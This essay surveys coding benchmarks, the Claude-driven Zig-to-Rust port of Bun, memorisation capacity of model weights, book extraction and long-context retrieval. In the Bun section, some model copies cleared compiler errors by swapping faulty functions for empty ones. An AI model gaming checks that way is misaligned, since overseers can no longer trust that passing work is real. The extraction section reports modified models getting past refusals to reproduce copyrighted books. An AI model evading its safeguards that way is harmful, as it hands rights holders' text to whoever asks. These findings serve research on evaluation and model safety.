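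Some of the original problems were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and published the best 500 in 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. This became the standard measure of coding ability. But in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores and urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems explained the slow progress.

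OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, or about 82. A model that failed all the flawed problems could score no more than about 84 percent on the benchmark, and the best models were already close to that limit.

The most common flaw was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In a problem from the project pylint, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but that name was not in the description, so a model could fix the fault and still fail by using another name. Other tests checked for repairs that were not in the description. In a problem from the mathematics project SymPy, the original programmers had fixed three faults at once and the tests covered all three, but the model was given a description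 of only one.

OpenAI's second reason was that models had learned some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged nearly impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them mentioned `edit_only`, a setting that the hidden tests required and that it had learned from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 try, for up to 15 rounds, to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce answers from memory. All three reproduced details of some original repairs, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

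OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of this benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, and human engineers counted 249. Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken.

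If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3 percent must have passed a fair number of the broken ones. This is possible because, although some flawed tests reject correct solutions, others check so little that an incomplete repair passes. The score therefore does not show what share of real programming jobs a model can do. But the rise over eight months almost certainly reflects a large improvement, since the tasks stayed the same and OpenAI found far less memorisation than in the earlier benchmark.

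### Larger jobs

METR, a research organisation, tests models on tasks rated by how long a human expert would need to do them. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, METR's collection had 19 software tasks rated at more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 14 of these at least some of the time but only four reliably.

Models can do more when they can easily check their own work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes two software projects, each of which might take a person between 3 and 30 years. Working almost alone, the models completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. They wrote tests, ran them and fixed whatever failed, so bad decisions seldom did lasting damage. The code quality was low, and the models tended to stop before trying hard improvements.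 The write-up doesn't identify the projects, so outsiders can't check the estimate of work completed.

The method also makes the results harder to interpret. A programmer who doesn't fully understand a system can still repair it by trying changes until the tests pass. A model working on code that can't be tested easily, such as the control software of a power station, would have to get much more right by reading alone.

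### The Bun port

The most detailed public account of a model working through a large existing program is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Bun is a set of tools for running and testing programs in JavaScript, the main programming language of the Web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it mostly in Zig, a fairly rare language. Sumner reports that an unreleased version of the model Claude Fable 5 translated all 535,496 lines of Zig into another language, Rust, in 11 days. He has an interest in the result, because Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him.

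He wanted to change languages because of errors in handling memory. A program has to release each piece of memory after using it. If it doesn't, it gradually uses up the computer's memory, and if it releases the same piece twice, it may crash. Zig programmers largely have to keep track of this themselves, whereas the Rust compiler rejects most code that contains the more dangerous of these errors.

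Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express common patterns from the Zig code in Rust. He then had copies of the model examine every field in Bun's data structures and determine from the code how long each one stayed in use. The Zig code rarely stated this, so the models had to infer it, often from several files. This is probably the best evidence in the account that the models could answer questions about a whole project, although Sumner does not report how many of the first answers were right.

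Up to 64 copies worked at once. One copy translated a file, at least two others looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. The reviewers saw only the new code and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case, a reviewer found that the new code, which had compiled without errors, released a piece of memory that another library was still using and would later release again.

The first full translation did not run. Correcting its structure revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the models then fixed. Sumner had to step in several times. Some copies interfered with one another's files, and others removed compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, until he changed their instructions.

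The job would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program would have needed about a year. At roughly ten tokens a line, the Zig code comes to about five million tokens, too many for any copy of the model to fit in its context window. The models processed some 78 billion tokens of input, equivalent to reading the entire program nearly 15,000 times, because they had to process much of the same text again at every step.

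### What Bun's tests could and could not verify

Bun already had a large set of tests, written in TypeScript, that check its behavior from the outside, so the team could run the same tests on the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, the Rust version passed 60,624 tests containing about 1.39 million checks. It also passed on the five other combinations of operating system and processor that the team tested. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test and that he confirmed the tests were running.

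These results are strong evidence that the two versions behave alike in the cases the tests cover. But by July 2026 the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but means different things. For example, programmers use an `assert` to check that something is true while the program runs. In Zig, the program carries out any instruction inside the check. The Rust version used `debug_assert!`, which the compiler removes from the copy that goes to users, along with everything inside it. One such check contained an instruction that Bun needed for refreshing web pages during development, so the feature worked on the developers' test copies but broke, in some cases, for users.

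Other faults appeared only with unusual inputs. For example, a model had left in a temporary value of 64 where the original used a much larger number. This cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272. Only very large projects reached the lower limit.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objects to relying on the tests at all. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asks why tests that had missed so many faults in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of new code that nobody had reviewed. Sumner did read a lot of it, but one person could not have read a million lines carefully in 11 days. Kelley is right that the tests cannot show that the Rust code is sound, but a port only has to be about as good as the original, and the tests are much better evidence of that.

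Use by other people has also been encouraging. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found the names of 563 Rust files from Bun inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used programming tool. The database company Prisma put the new version into service and found that it behaved better than the old one under its own conditions, but warned that people still needed to review the translated code. Sumner and four colleagues announced the finished version in *Bun 1.4* (2026) on 20 August. Bun 1.4.1 fixed 202 issues in September, though many of these may be older than the port.

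The port shows that models can follow a large program in a fairly rare language closely enough to reproduce nearly all of its tested behaviour. It is weaker evidence that they understood why Bun works as it does, because Sumner asked for a close translation that kept the original design, and a translator can copy a design without being able to explain or improve it.

### What no program can decide

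Models will never be able to answer some questions about code, however good they become. In 1953, the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem stating that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given *non-trivial* property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't, such as printing the word "error" at some point.

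The argument shows that such a procedure could also solve a problem that Alan Turing had proved unsolvable in 1936. For the example of printing "error", it goes as follows:

1. Suppose a procedure D can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print "error".
2. Take any program X and an input for it. Write a new program, B, that runs X on this input without printing anything, and then prints "error" if X finishes.
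3. B prints "error" exactly when X finishes, so applying D to B reveals whether X ever finishes.
4. Turing proved that no procedure can reveal this for every program and input, so D cannot exist.

Turing's proof starts from the assumption that some procedure can always tell whether a program finishes. Someone could then use that procedure to write a program T that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would finish when given its own text. T runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. Given its own text, T would then finish if and only if it did not finish, which is a contradiction.

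The same steps work for other properties. Instead of printing "error", B behaves like some program that has the property. This works only if a program that runs forever and does nothing lacks the property. If such a program has the property, the argument uses the opposite property instead.

Rice's theorem therefore rules out a machine that can analyse every possible program correctly, but it doesn't rule out less ambitious ones, which can be very useful. The Rust compiler, for instance, accepts ordinary code only if it can establish that the code handles memory safely, so it rejects some harmless programs. Programmers can mark a passage as `unsafe` to take responsibility for it themselves, and about 4 percent of Bun's Rust code is in such passages.

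People have no known way around the limit either. A beginner can write a program that takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before stopping. Nobody has proved that the program stops for every starting number, yet any programmer would say they understand the code. A machine could understand all existing code as well as the best programmers and still be unable to answer some questions about it.

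The theorem also does not prevent people or machines from proving that a particular program is correct. The team behind seL4, the core of an operating system, proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C match a precise written specification, though the proof took years. Gary Marcus has proposed 10,000 lines of bug-free code as a criterion for AI, and a proof like seL4's would be far more convincing evidence that code meets it than any number of passed tests.

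## How much a model can store in its weights

The copies of Claude that translated Bun could reread the Zig code whenever they needed it. A language model that can't reread a text and has no outside store must rely on its parameters to remember it. Several research groups have tried to measure how much the parameters can hold.

### How training leaves traces of a text

Suppose a training corpus includes the sentence "The Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born on June 24, 1896." Training on it makes "June 24" slightly more probable after "Mohammed Racim was born on". The next batch of text is about other things, and training on it changes many of the same parameters, which may undo part of this effect. If the date appears again on other pages, the small changes add up until the model reliably predicts it.

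*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reviews studies of where models store such facts. Some layers of the network work somewhat like a lookup table. A name in the input activates certain units, which raise the probability of tokens associated with that name. Researchers have located individual facts in a model and edited them.

But training also teaches a model spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and a good prediction may come from any of these rather than from memorised text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) separates memorisation from such general patterns by measuring compression. A program can use a language model to compress text by storing each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes about 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes about 10.

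Let θ be a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language, and θ̂ the trained model under examination. The amount of a text x that θ̂ has memorised is

M(x) = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂)

where H is the length in bits of the shortest compressed version of x that the models after the bar make possible. For the second term, Morris and colleagues use whichever model gives the text the higher probability.

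The reference model can only guess a telephone number of seven random digits, so it gives the number a probability of one in 10 million, and encoding it takes about 23 bits. If the trained model gives the number a probability of one half, encoding it takes 1 bit, and the model has memorised about 22 bits. A model may also correctly state that 2^100 is 1,267,650,600,228,229,401,496,703,205,376. If the reference model can do the multiplication too, both models give the digits a high probability, and the formula counts almost nothing as memorised.

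This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of remembering. Any good reference model predicts that Paris is the capital of France, so that fact counts as generalisation under the formula, even though a model can only have learned it from text.

To measure total capacity, Morris and colleagues trained models on strings of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so there were no general patterns to learn. Each token carries 11 bits (2^11 = 2,048), so each string carries 704 bits. The models stored small collections of strings completely, but with larger collections the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 bits with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the precision added only 9 percent.

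The paper describes models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, but its capacity measurements come from models with about 100,000 to 20 million. The researchers used the largest models to test a related prediction about how easily an outsider can tell whether a text was in the training data.

The random strings were also repeated far more often in training than most real text is. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 million parameters is full after about 41,000 strings, and a training run of the length used in the study would process each of these about 50,000 times. A model of that size trained on eight million strings processed each one only about 250 times and retained a little over half as much information.

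Models trained on real Web text stored details of individual passages until they reached capacity. After that, they became better at predicting unseen text, while their memory of particular passages declined. This is probably because a model at capacity can improve only by storing what many passages have in common. Models trained on the largest collections, from which the researchers had removed duplicates, could complete passages from their training data no more often than passages outside it.

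### Why other measurements are lower

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity with facts instead of random strings and found that a model can store about 2 bits per parameter. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, and turned these details into short biographies.

They used the number of possible answers to calculate how much information each biography contained. A birth date was one of 67,200, which is about 16 bits. The place of work added no information because the employer determined it. The other five facts, including the birth date, came to about 47 bits, so a model that stores 2 bits per parameter needs only about 23 parameters for each person.

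In measuring capacity, Morris and colleagues counted everything in a random string as information to store, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, though their models also had to learn the English sentences around them. Those models also had to be able to use a stored fact to answer a question, such as when someone's birthday was, as well as to continue the biography.

The figure of 2 bits also requires each fact to appear 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, it falls to 1 bit. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, the capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Labelling the useful text, much as a Web address identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss to a factor of two.

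In a more recent paper, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) adapted Morris and colleagues' method and measured a still lower capacity, about 0.785 bits per parameter. Their models were small, with two layers, and learned a single random label for each four-token input, whereas Morris and colleagues' models learned to predict whole strings. Network design and training length may also explain part of the gap. Capacity evidently depends on the task and the training, so the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter does not apply to all language models.

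Some theoretical results are far more optimistic, but at least one requires much more precise parameters than real models have. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, prove that a model can memorise N labels with only about √N parameters, if the inputs are sufficiently different from one another. By that rule, a million parameters could store a trillion yes-or-no answers. If the answers are random, they contain a trillion bits, so each parameter would need about a million bits of precision, compared with 4 to 32 in real models.

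### Comparing capacity with the amount of text

According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is

1.6 × 10^12 × 3.6 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.72 × 10^12 bytes

or about 0.7 terabytes. At 4 bytes per token, its corpus of 33 trillion tokens takes up 132 terabytes as plain text. If it compresses to one bit per byte, an eighth of its size, it still takes up 16.5. The model could therefore hold about 4 percent of the text on which DeepSeek trained it.

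The same arithmetic gives the number of parameters needed to store larger bodies of text word for word:

| Body of text | Tokens (trillions) | Compressed size (terabytes) | Parameters needed (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All published books | about 17 | 8.5 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corpus | 33 | 16.5 | 37 |
| Indexed Web | 510 | 255 | 570 |
| Whole Web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,550 | 3,400 |

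A model would need to be about 350 times the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to store the indexed Web. At 16 bits each, its parameters would take up over 1,100 terabytes, more than half the size of the uncompressed text.

The figure of one bit per byte is an assumption, equivalent to 4 bits per token, or to predicting each token with a typical probability of one in sixteen. A method that needed only half a bit per byte would halve the figures in the last two columns. Duplicate pages also compress to almost nothing, so the distinct content of the Web is smaller than the table implies.

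Most of the other assumptions raise the estimate of how much the model can store. The calculation applies a result from models with at most 20 million parameters to one 80,000 times larger. It also assumes that the model is trained on every passage often enough to store it, and that it needs no parameters for grammar or reasoning.

DeepSeek's design makes 3.6 bits per parameter especially doubtful. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its parameters among many small networks and uses only a few of these for each token, so each token uses 49 billion of the 1.6 trillion parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li found that this division reduced capacity by a factor of only 1.3. But DeepSeek stores the parameters of these small networks as 4-bit numbers, so they cannot hold more than 4 bits each, and 3.6 would be 90 percent of that maximum. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the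 parameters of finished models to 4 bits, capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter. DeepSeek included the rounding in its later training, which probably reduces the loss. At 0.7 bits per parameter, the model would hold 0.14 terabytes, less than 1 percent of its compressed corpus.

### Books that models can reproduce

A model that can store only a few percent of its training text could store a little of every work or nearly all of a few. Experiments on *extraction*, which means getting a model to reproduce a training text word for word, show that some models store certain books almost in full.

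Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, examined 14 open models and 200 books from Books3, the pirated collection that Anthropic also downloaded. They counted a passage of 50 tokens as memorised if the model would reproduce it exactly in at least one attempt in 1,000. This is a strict test, because a model that gave every correct token a probability of 87 percent would only just pass. In a novel published after the models' training, only the copyright notice and some well-known quotations came close to this threshold.

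By this standard, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*. It would reproduce passages covering 43 percent of the Harry Potter book at least half the time. The researchers also got it to generate the entire book almost perfectly.

The same model had memorised only about 0.6 percent of passages across all of Books3. It could reproduce less than 2 percent of most of the 200 books, even though the researchers had chosen half of them partly for their fame or their role in a lawsuit. It could reproduce less than 0.4 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta.

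By the storage calculation, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold about 0.4 percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus, the size Meta reported for Llama 3. The average of 0.6 percent is of the same order of magnitude, but the two percentages measure different things, so the close match is partly luck.

Repetition explains much of the unevenness. Cooper and colleagues also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model trained without whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The only passages it could reproduce were a few in which Coates quotes widely copied texts, such as the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Many websites also quote Harry Potter, and a corpus may contain several copies of the book.

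Commercial models have also memorised nearly all of some books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four models on thirteen books in August and September 2025, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent with Grok 3 and 4.0 percent with GPT-4.1. Claude also reproduced over 94 percent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other attempts recovered 10 percent of a book or less, and they could not extract *The Duchess War*, a less famous romance, from any of the four models.

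The settings differed from model to model, so these percentages do not rank the models by how much they memorized. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of Harry Potter, so its 4 percent is weak evidence of how much of the book its weights contain.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that refusals can hide what a model has memorised. They tested models on 81 books by 47 authors. The released version of GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. Modified versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some books, including single passages of more than 460 words. The modification did not supply this text, so it must already have been in the weights.

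The highest percentages overstate how much continuous text the models could produce. Liu and colleagues counted any match of five words or more and combined 100 attempts at each excerpt. In their main experiment, about three quarters of the matching text was in runs of five to nine words. But GPT-4o also reproduced 69 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 44 percent of *The Hunger Games* in runs of over 50 words.

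The three models had memorised largely the same passages of the same books. If the forecast counts what all computers remember together, the total is less than the sum of what each model remembers, because a passage missing from one company's model is likely to be missing from the others'. Liu and colleagues attribute the overlap mainly to shared training data, so models trained on different libraries might remember more between them.

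### Recall of obscure facts

Most people would be satisfied if a machine knew the contents of every book, even if it couldn't recite them. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of knowledge with 1,000 short questions, such as Mohammed Racim's date of birth or the university where David Hibbett took his first degree. Models must answer without searching the Web. The researchers, who work at Google, built the test from an older OpenAI benchmark by removing errors, near-duplicates and questions whose source pages belonged to publishers that restrict AI companies' use of their sites.

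| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Not attempted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8 | 59.5 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3 | 23.1 | 59.6 |

The scores are from September 2025, and newer models have since replaced all five. The questions are also harder than a fair sample of facts, because the researchers discarded many that every leading model could answer. Models with a search tool answered nearly all the questions, so most of the errors made without one were failures of memory.

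*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* covers a wider range, with 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. The easiest questions are about facts that appear on many pages. The hardest are about facts such as the founding year of a little-known museum, or a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. According to Li, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters cannot reliably name the field and a piece of work of a computer scientist whose papers have only 10 to 50 citations.

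Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in parameters added about the same number of percentage points to the share of correct answers. Newer models were no better than older ones of the same size, in contrast to a well-known estimate that capability per parameter doubles every three and a half months. Li's explanation is that better training can compress a skill such as reasoning into fewer parameters, but a model has to store a fact such as the founding year of a museum, because nobody can work it out from general principles.

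The study is a preprint by a single author, Li, at the company Pine AI. Its selection of questions helped to produce this pattern, because Li removed any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong. Larger models may also know more partly because developers train them on more text.

DeepSeek's two V4 models help to separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training text, because they were trained on almost the same amount. The smaller model, V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash has less knowledge than V4-Pro but reasons about as well when given more time. This supports Li's view that facts take up parameters in a way that reasoning does not.

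A model that gives a wrong answer may still have the fact stored in its weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tests for the same fact in several ways, such as having a model complete a passage from the source, answer a question without it, or choose from a list, and argues that recall is the bottleneck. If so, models store more facts than their scores suggest, though a fact that a model can't retrieve when someone needs it isn't remembered in any useful sense. Better training might make some of these facts retrievable.

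### Why rare facts go first and false answers replace them

People write down some facts far more often than others. Suppose the most common fact in a corpus appears a billion times, and the fact ranked k appears a billion divided by k times. The millionth fact then appears 1,000 times, the ten-millionth 100 times and the billionth once. By Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements, a model could store the millionth fact at 2 bits per parameter and the ten-millionth at 1 bit, but it would retain almost nothing of the billionth.

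This also explains why recall improves so slowly with model size. To recall the ten million most common facts instead of the million most common, a model must store ten times as many, and the rarest of them appear a tenth as often in its training data. Most facts in an archive or a parish history are among the rarest, because only one or two people ever wrote them down.

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token even when it has not stored the relevant fact. It has learned from millions of biographies that a date follows "Mohammed Racim was born on", and perhaps that this artist was born in the late nineteenth century. It may state the most probable date as fluently as one it has stored. If it has stored only the year, a guess at the day has about one chance in 365 of being right.

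The same thing happens with longer texts. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, the model wrote an opening with the same characters and a similar pale figure among the trees, but mostly different sentences. Li reports that in 2024, GPT-4o recognized a student hacking contest at a Chinese university but invented the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones.

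Developers can train a model to answer "I don't know". Claude Opus 4 declined to answer almost two thirds of the SimpleQA Verified questions and gave far fewer wrong answers than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a model that often declines may also decline questions it could have answered. Li found that refusals can lower a model's score by tens of percentage points.

Scoring rules can also reward guessing. Haas and colleagues combine the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If a model attempts A of N questions and gets C right, its score is

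F = 2C / (N + A)

If a model attempts one more question, with probability p of being right, it adds 1 to A and, on average, p to C. This raises the score whenever p is greater than C/(N + A), which is half of F. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.6 percent, so it would gain from any guess with more than a 28 percent chance of being right. Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3 percent, so it would need a chance of only about 14 percent. Li's test has no penalty for wrong answers, so guessing can never lower the score.

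### Whether weights alone could remember everything

A model's weights alone cannot store all human writing word for word, at least not by 2029. Even the indexed Web would need about 570 trillion parameters on favourable assumptions, and the model would have to process the text many times. A hundred passes would take about 5 × 10^30 calculations, even if the model used only 3 percent of its parameters for each token, as DeepSeek's model does. That is about a hundred times the computation Epoch expected for the largest training run of 2028.

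Remembering the facts without the wording would take much less room. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, about 20 billion words, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or about 0.7 bits per word. If other books are no denser, the roughly 14 trillion words in all the world's books contain about 9 trillion bits. Storing them at 1 bit per parameter would take a model less than six times the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Training a model of that size and a similar design on the books a hundred times would take about 3 × 10^27 calculations, well within Epoch's projection for 2028.

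This estimate is probably too optimistic. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure for Wikipedia and textbooks is a judgement, and they count only facts that connect a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person's birthday. Such facts, like NELL's relations, leave out most of an argument or a plot. Li also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that storing the facts in Wikidata, a single free database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 training passes. Still, neither storage nor computing power clearly rules out a model that remembers the main facts in every book.

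No model released so far appears close to passing an exam on 1,000 randomly chosen library books without copies to consult. Most of the books would be obscure, and current models remember obscure books worst. Developers also have little reason to build a model that could pass, since a compressed copy of every book would take up 8.5 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk.

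## Memory outside the weights

Storing every book on a hard disk helps a language model only if the right text reaches the model when it answers a question. Developers can put text straight into the context window, or use a search program to select passages to put there. They can also keep training a finished model on new text, hoping it will retain that text without losing what it learned earlier.

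### How attention works and what it costs

A model uses the text in its context window through a calculation called *attention*, which lets each token draw information from the tokens before it. The model computes three vectors from each token, called the query, key and value. In "The minister denied writing the letters, but the newspaper printed them", the query for "them" should closely match the key for "letters". The model then mixes much of the value for "letters" into its representation of "them", so it can keep track of what the newspaper printed.

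To measure the match, the model multiplies the numbers in the query q by the corresponding numbers in each key k and adds up the results. It then turns these scores into weights that sum to 1:

weight of token i = exp(q · kᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(q · kⱼ)

Real models also scale the scores by a constant. The output is the average of the values, using these weights. A large model repeats this calculation many times for each token, across dozens of layers.

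The model compares every token with all the earlier ones, so processing a text of n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons each time. A novel of 125,000 tokens takes about 8 billion comparisons. Eight such novels, or a million tokens, take about 500 billion, which is 64 times as many comparisons for eight times as much text.

The model also has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens, because it may use them to process any later token. In a common design, this *cache* takes up 4,096 bytes per token in each layer. With that design, a model with 61 layers, the number in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would need about 250 gigabytes to cache one user's million tokens.

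### How DeepSeek V4 handles a million tokens

*DeepSeek-V4* describes two ways of shrinking the cache, which alternate from layer to layer through most of the model. The first merges the keys and values of every four tokens into a single entry, leaving 250,000 entries for a full window. A fast scoring step then picks the 1,024 entries that look most relevant to the current token, and the model attends only to those. The second merges every 128 tokens into one entry, leaving about 7,800, few enough for the model to attend to them all. Both kinds of layer also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, so the model has the exact wording of the last few sentences.

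The number of comparisons still grows with the square of the length, because the scoring step has to check every merged entry for every new token, but each check takes little computation. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that at a million tokens the model needs 27 percent as much computation per token as its predecessor, and 10 percent as much cache. The cache is about 2 percent of the size it would be in the common design above, or 5 gigabytes. The text itself takes up about 4 megabytes, so even the compressed cache is more than a thousand times larger than the text.

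Normally the cache disappears when the conversation ends. DeepSeek saves the compressed entries to disk, so the model can reuse them in a later request instead of reading the same text again. This is a modest form of lasting memory, but it works only when the new request starts with exactly the same words, because each token's entries depend on everything before it. A company could store a cache for each of a thousand novels, but the model couldn't simply join two of the caches to compare the books.

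A million tokens is also very little compared with all the text in the world. The indexed Web contains 510 trillion tokens, which would fill about 500 million windows of this size. A model could read them one after another, but it would lose each window's contents before starting the next.

### Finding a phrase and combining facts

The simplest test of a long context window hides one sentence in a lot of unrelated text and asks a question which that sentence answers. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered such questions correctly nearly every time across their entire windows, up to a million tokens. ChatGPT was less reliable. When instructed not to make anything up, it extracted 90.3 percent of the facts overall but only 72.0 percent when its window was full. The instructions appear to have made it leave out facts that were in the text.

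*SCOUT* (2026) warns that such results create an illusion that long contexts are a solved problem. It cites an earlier benchmark in which accuracy dropped sharply beyond 100,000 tokens when the text only implied the key information. A question about a hidden sentence often shares words with it, so a model can find the sentence by matching those words. Matching is not enough when the answer depends on a date in one document and a name in another.

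*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports how accurately eleven models answered questions about sets of documents totalling 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. Their accuracy fell by an average of 23.9 percentage points from the shortest length to the longest. It fell most on questions that required combining several documents. On these, Qwen3 Coder, a large Alibaba model, fell from 93 to 61 percent, though at 200,000 tokens it still scored 82 percent on a measure of how well the documents supported its answers. At the same length, GLM 4.6 invented answers to nearly three quarters of the questions about things that didn't exist.

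The longer sets also contained more documents to combine, so part of that fall may come from harder questions. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) helps separate the effects of length and difficulty, because its artificial tasks are all about 128,000 tokens long. The models tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Several models did well on the easier tasks, but performance collapsed as the tasks became harder at that length. The size of a model's window is evidently a poor guide to how much the model can do with the text inside it.

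DeepSeek tested its own models and two competitors' models on MRCR and CorpusQA at the full million tokens. In MRCR, a model must find one particular reply in a long conversation that contains several similar ones. CorpusQA uses large collections of documents, and DeepSeek considers it closer to real use.

| Model | MRCR, 1 million tokens (%) | CorpusQA, 1 million tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
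| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, maximum reasoning | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 44.7 | 35.6 |

With reasoning on, all three models in the table score more than 20 points lower on CorpusQA than on the other test, although the two tests use different scoring rules. Letting DeepSeek's model reason in writing before answering made an even bigger difference. A model that reasons can copy out the relevant facts as it finds them and then work from that short list. DeepSeek ran these tests itself and could not include GPT-5.4, which failed to respond to many of the queries.

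The attention formula suggests one reason why long texts cause trouble. Suppose the token that matters has a score of 10 and every other token has a score of 0. Since exp(10) is about 22,000, the important token gets 96 percent of the weight among a thousand others, but only 2 percent among a million. A model can learn to produce larger differences in score, and selecting 1,024 entries excludes most of the irrelevant tokens. But the selection step can also leave out something important, and the risk is greater when a question depends on fifty scattered facts, because any of them could be missed.

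Long contexts are harder still for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using other programs. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), most models completed over 70 percent of tasks when the description of the agent's surroundings was 8,000 tokens long, and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96 percent. Accuracy dropped quickly as the description got longer. Once it no longer fitted in the context window, the software cut off the oldest part, and the agents had to keep fetching things they had already read.

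### How retrieval answers a question

*Retrieval* avoids the size limit by keeping the documents outside the model and bringing in only a few passages at a time. Suppose a town's archive holds 10,000 letters to the council, and a historian asks why the council closed the mill bridge in 1911.

1. Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the letters into passages of about 200 words.
2. An encoder turns each passage into a vector. The system stores the vectors in an index, along with the original text.
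3. When the historian asks the question, the encoder turns it into a vector too. A search program finds the hundred or so passages whose vectors are most similar.
4. A slower model compares each of these passages with the question and keeps the best ten.
5. The system places the ten passages in the context window with the question, and the language model writes an answer, ideally naming the letters it used.

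Each step can fail. If one passage ends with "I write about the mill bridge" and the next begins "The east pier moved four inches in the flood", the split separates the cause from the name of the bridge, and the search may return only the first passage. The language model may fail to use a good passage or may add a plausible reason that isn't in the text.

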